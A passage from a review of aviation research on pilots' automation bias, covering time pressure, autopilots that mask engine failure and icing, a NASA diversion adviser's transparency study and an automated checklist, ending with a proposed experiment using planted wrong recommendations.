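McGuirl and Sarter had no unaided group, so their result shows that the changing display was better than a fixed figure, but not that either was better than no aid. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* describes a later NASA test that included such a group. In it, 29 pilots flew the same approach and missed approach in icing, some with ordinary displays and some with added warnings and cues about the limits of safe flight. This design can measure how much the cues help, but some of the cues would have to be wrong to measure the harm from relying on them.

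### Conflicting information and too little time

Pilots have to work quickly when they are in ice or believe an engine is on fire. Mosier, Sethi and colleagues studied how time pressure affects diagnosis in a 2007 experiment, *What You Don't Know CAN Hurt You*. Mosier summarizes the results.

When the information conflicted, pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information, and double-checked more of it. So pilots respond to a conflict as an instructor would want, at least when they notice it.

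By contrast, pilots who had to reach a diagnosis quickly searched significantly less thoroughly, tended to miss relevant information and were less accurate. Conflicting information made the effect of time pressure worse. This makes sense, because a quick look is enough when every indicator agrees but not when pilots have to resolve a conflict.

This may help explain why the Ames pilots broke the rule they later endorsed on the questionnaire, since in the simulator they thought they had a fire.

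The comparison is limited because the 2007 experiment dealt with contradictory indicators, and misdiagnosing those is not necessarily a commission error. The time pressure in that experiment also came from outside, whereas the pilots in the mini-ACFS apparently put most of it on themselves, since a glance at the other indicators would have taken only a few seconds. Airlines can train crews to know how many seconds they have before a delay matters, even though they can't slow down a fire.

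### When the autopilot hides the symptoms

These experiments all concern wrong advice or conflicting evidence. Researchers have studied omission errors less, and the most relevant later experiment concerns an unusual kind. An autopilot that is working perfectly can keep a crew from noticing a problem, because it corrects the movements that would have revealed the problem.

Two accidents show how this happens. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered against the resulting pull while the aircraft slowed down. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. In January 2021, the left thrust lever of a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 moved backwards during a climbing right turn. The aircraft slowly rolled to the left, and the crew did not notice until a bank warning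 sounded. By then the autopilot had turned the control wheel far to the right, which apparently convinced the crew that they were banking too far right. The pilot steered left, and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

Ice can cause the same problem. In computer simulations by Bragg and colleagues, an aircraft whose autopilot held a fixed altitude in severe icing could stall, especially at low speed. Under official US guidance for small aircraft, pilots should consider not using the autopilot when they can see ice, because the autopilot may keep them from feeling the change in handling.

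In *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, van den Eijkel (2023) tested whether pilots notice such problems later with the autopilot on than when flying by hand. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft both ways at Delft University of Technology, facing an engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice.

Detection times for the engine failure did not differ significantly between manual and automatic flight, and the difference for the ice was only marginally significant. But the pilots detected the problems in clearly different ways in the two conditions. Van den Eijkel suggests that two effects work against each other, because steering lets a pilot feel the aircraft pull but leaves less attention for the instruments.

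Of the experiments with pilots, this one is the closest to the W/PANES comparison, in which students with an aid missed far more unannounced events than students without one. The pilots showed no similar increase. One possible reason is that an autopilot doesn't announce faults, so the pilots had no message to wait for. They also knew they were in an experiment, and were probably more alert than they would be on a long, quiet night flight.

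The experiment could also have missed a real effect. If every pilot flew every combination, the experiment had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

Pilots who rested their hands on the controls detected problems significantly sooner. When the autopilot moves the controls as it steers, a pilot can feel it correcting more and more to one side. Keeping hands on the controls would be a very easy remedy, but the finding has the same weakness as the Ames result on pilots who felt accountable. If the pilots chose where to put their hands, the more watchful ones may have kept them on the controls. The remedy would also not help on aircraft whose controls stay still while the autopilot is flying, such as Airbus airliners with sidesticks.

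### Advisers for diversions and checklists

Newer aids handle larger parts of a pilot's work. NASA developed one for flights with fewer pilots on board. It recommends an airport when an aircraft can't reach its destination, and a ground operator decides whether to accept. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a 2016 test of the aid at Ames with 12 airline pilots acting as ground operators. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure and had to divert six aircraft in each, for 36 decisions in all.

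The researchers varied how much the system explained. In the simplest version, pilots saw the recommended airport and runway with some basic facts. The second version added the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, and the third added the reasons for that estimate. In every version, pilots could open the weather reports and approach charts behind the recommendation.

| | Recommendation only | With an estimate, or an estimate and reasons |
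|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather or charts, low-risk landing | 61–65% (both risk levels) | 28–34% |
| Checked the weather or charts, high-risk landing | 61–65% (both risk levels) | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk landing | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk landing | 73% | 76–78% |

The pilots checked much less when they had an estimate. Adding the reasons made no clear difference to their checking, although they trusted the system most when they had the reasons. This doesn't fit well with the idea that explanations protect people from bad advice. The pilots seem to have treated the explanation as a reason not to check it against the weather report.

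Checking less can be sensible. When the estimate showed a low risk, the pilots used the time they saved on the aircraft in more trouble, and when it showed a high risk, they kept looking for another airport. Without the estimates, they wasted time by searching as much for the easy landings as for the hard ones.

Whether they relied on the system too much is impossible to say, because the researchers did not plant any wrong recommendations. Pilots chose the recommended runway in 73 to 95 percent of cases, but a high rate of agreement with good advice is not an error. (The paper's abstract says that agreement rose with the amount of explanation. The test in the paper found no significant effect.)

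The same program calculates both the recommendation and the risk estimate, so one error can affect both. If it works from an old weather report, for example, it may recommend a bad runway and give it a good score. Pilots who saw good scores checked least, so they might not notice the mistake.

In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (2021), Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues tested a more automated checklist than those Degani and Palmer had tested in 1991. It carries out many of the steps itself once the pilot presses a button. Twelve pilots dealt with an electrical failure and a hydraulic failure, six with the new checklist and six with a copy of the Boeing 787's. The new checklist cut completion time by 31 percent for the electrical failure and 42 percent for the hydraulic one, without changing the workload pilots reported.

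Differences between the pilots may explain some of the time saved. Those with the new checklist were younger, averaging 35 years old compared with 44, and had fewer flying hours. With only six pilots in each group, such differences can affect the results.

The designers left the most dangerous steps to the pilots. The program does not move thrust levers or engine start levers, operate guarded switches or do anything irreversible. As usual, both pilots must agree before taking these steps. These limits would keep the program from shutting down a working engine on its own, but they would not have prevented the Ames shutdowns, in which the pilots moved the controls themselves.

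Linskens and colleagues state that they did not study automation bias. Both failures were real, and the checklist was right each time. The pilots complained that the program gave them too little feedback on what it was doing. Segal had raised a similar concern about the Ames checklists.

The table compares these designs with the Ames pilot studies on the two features that matter most for measuring commission errors.

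| Experiment | Pilots | Comparison without the aid | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames, pilots alone (1998) | 25 | No | One false message |
| Ames, crews (2001) | 48 | No | One false message |
| Layton and colleagues | 30 | Yes, routes sketched by hand | A poor suggested route |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 27 | Yes, nine pilots | About six approaches in 20 |
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 | No | On some approaches |
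| van den Eijkel | 20 | Yes, flying by hand | None |
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 | No | None |
| Linskens and colleagues | 12 | Standard electronic checklist | None |

Only the 2001 icing experiment included both an unaided group and repeated wrong directives, but its aid was wrong far more often than any airline would accept. The two experiments with the most modern advisers are the least informative about errors, and both predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, which can generate fluent justifications for bad recommendations. No published experiment appears to report how often airline pilots follow planted errors from such a system.

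The diversion task would be a good place to start. A researcher could give the program an outdated weather report for three of the 36 aircraft and leave the correct report where the pilot can open it. With 12 pilots, this would produce 36 wrong recommendations, each of which a pilot could catch in a few seconds. A second group could choose airports for the same aircraft without any recommendation, to show how many of the bad choices pilots would have made anyway.
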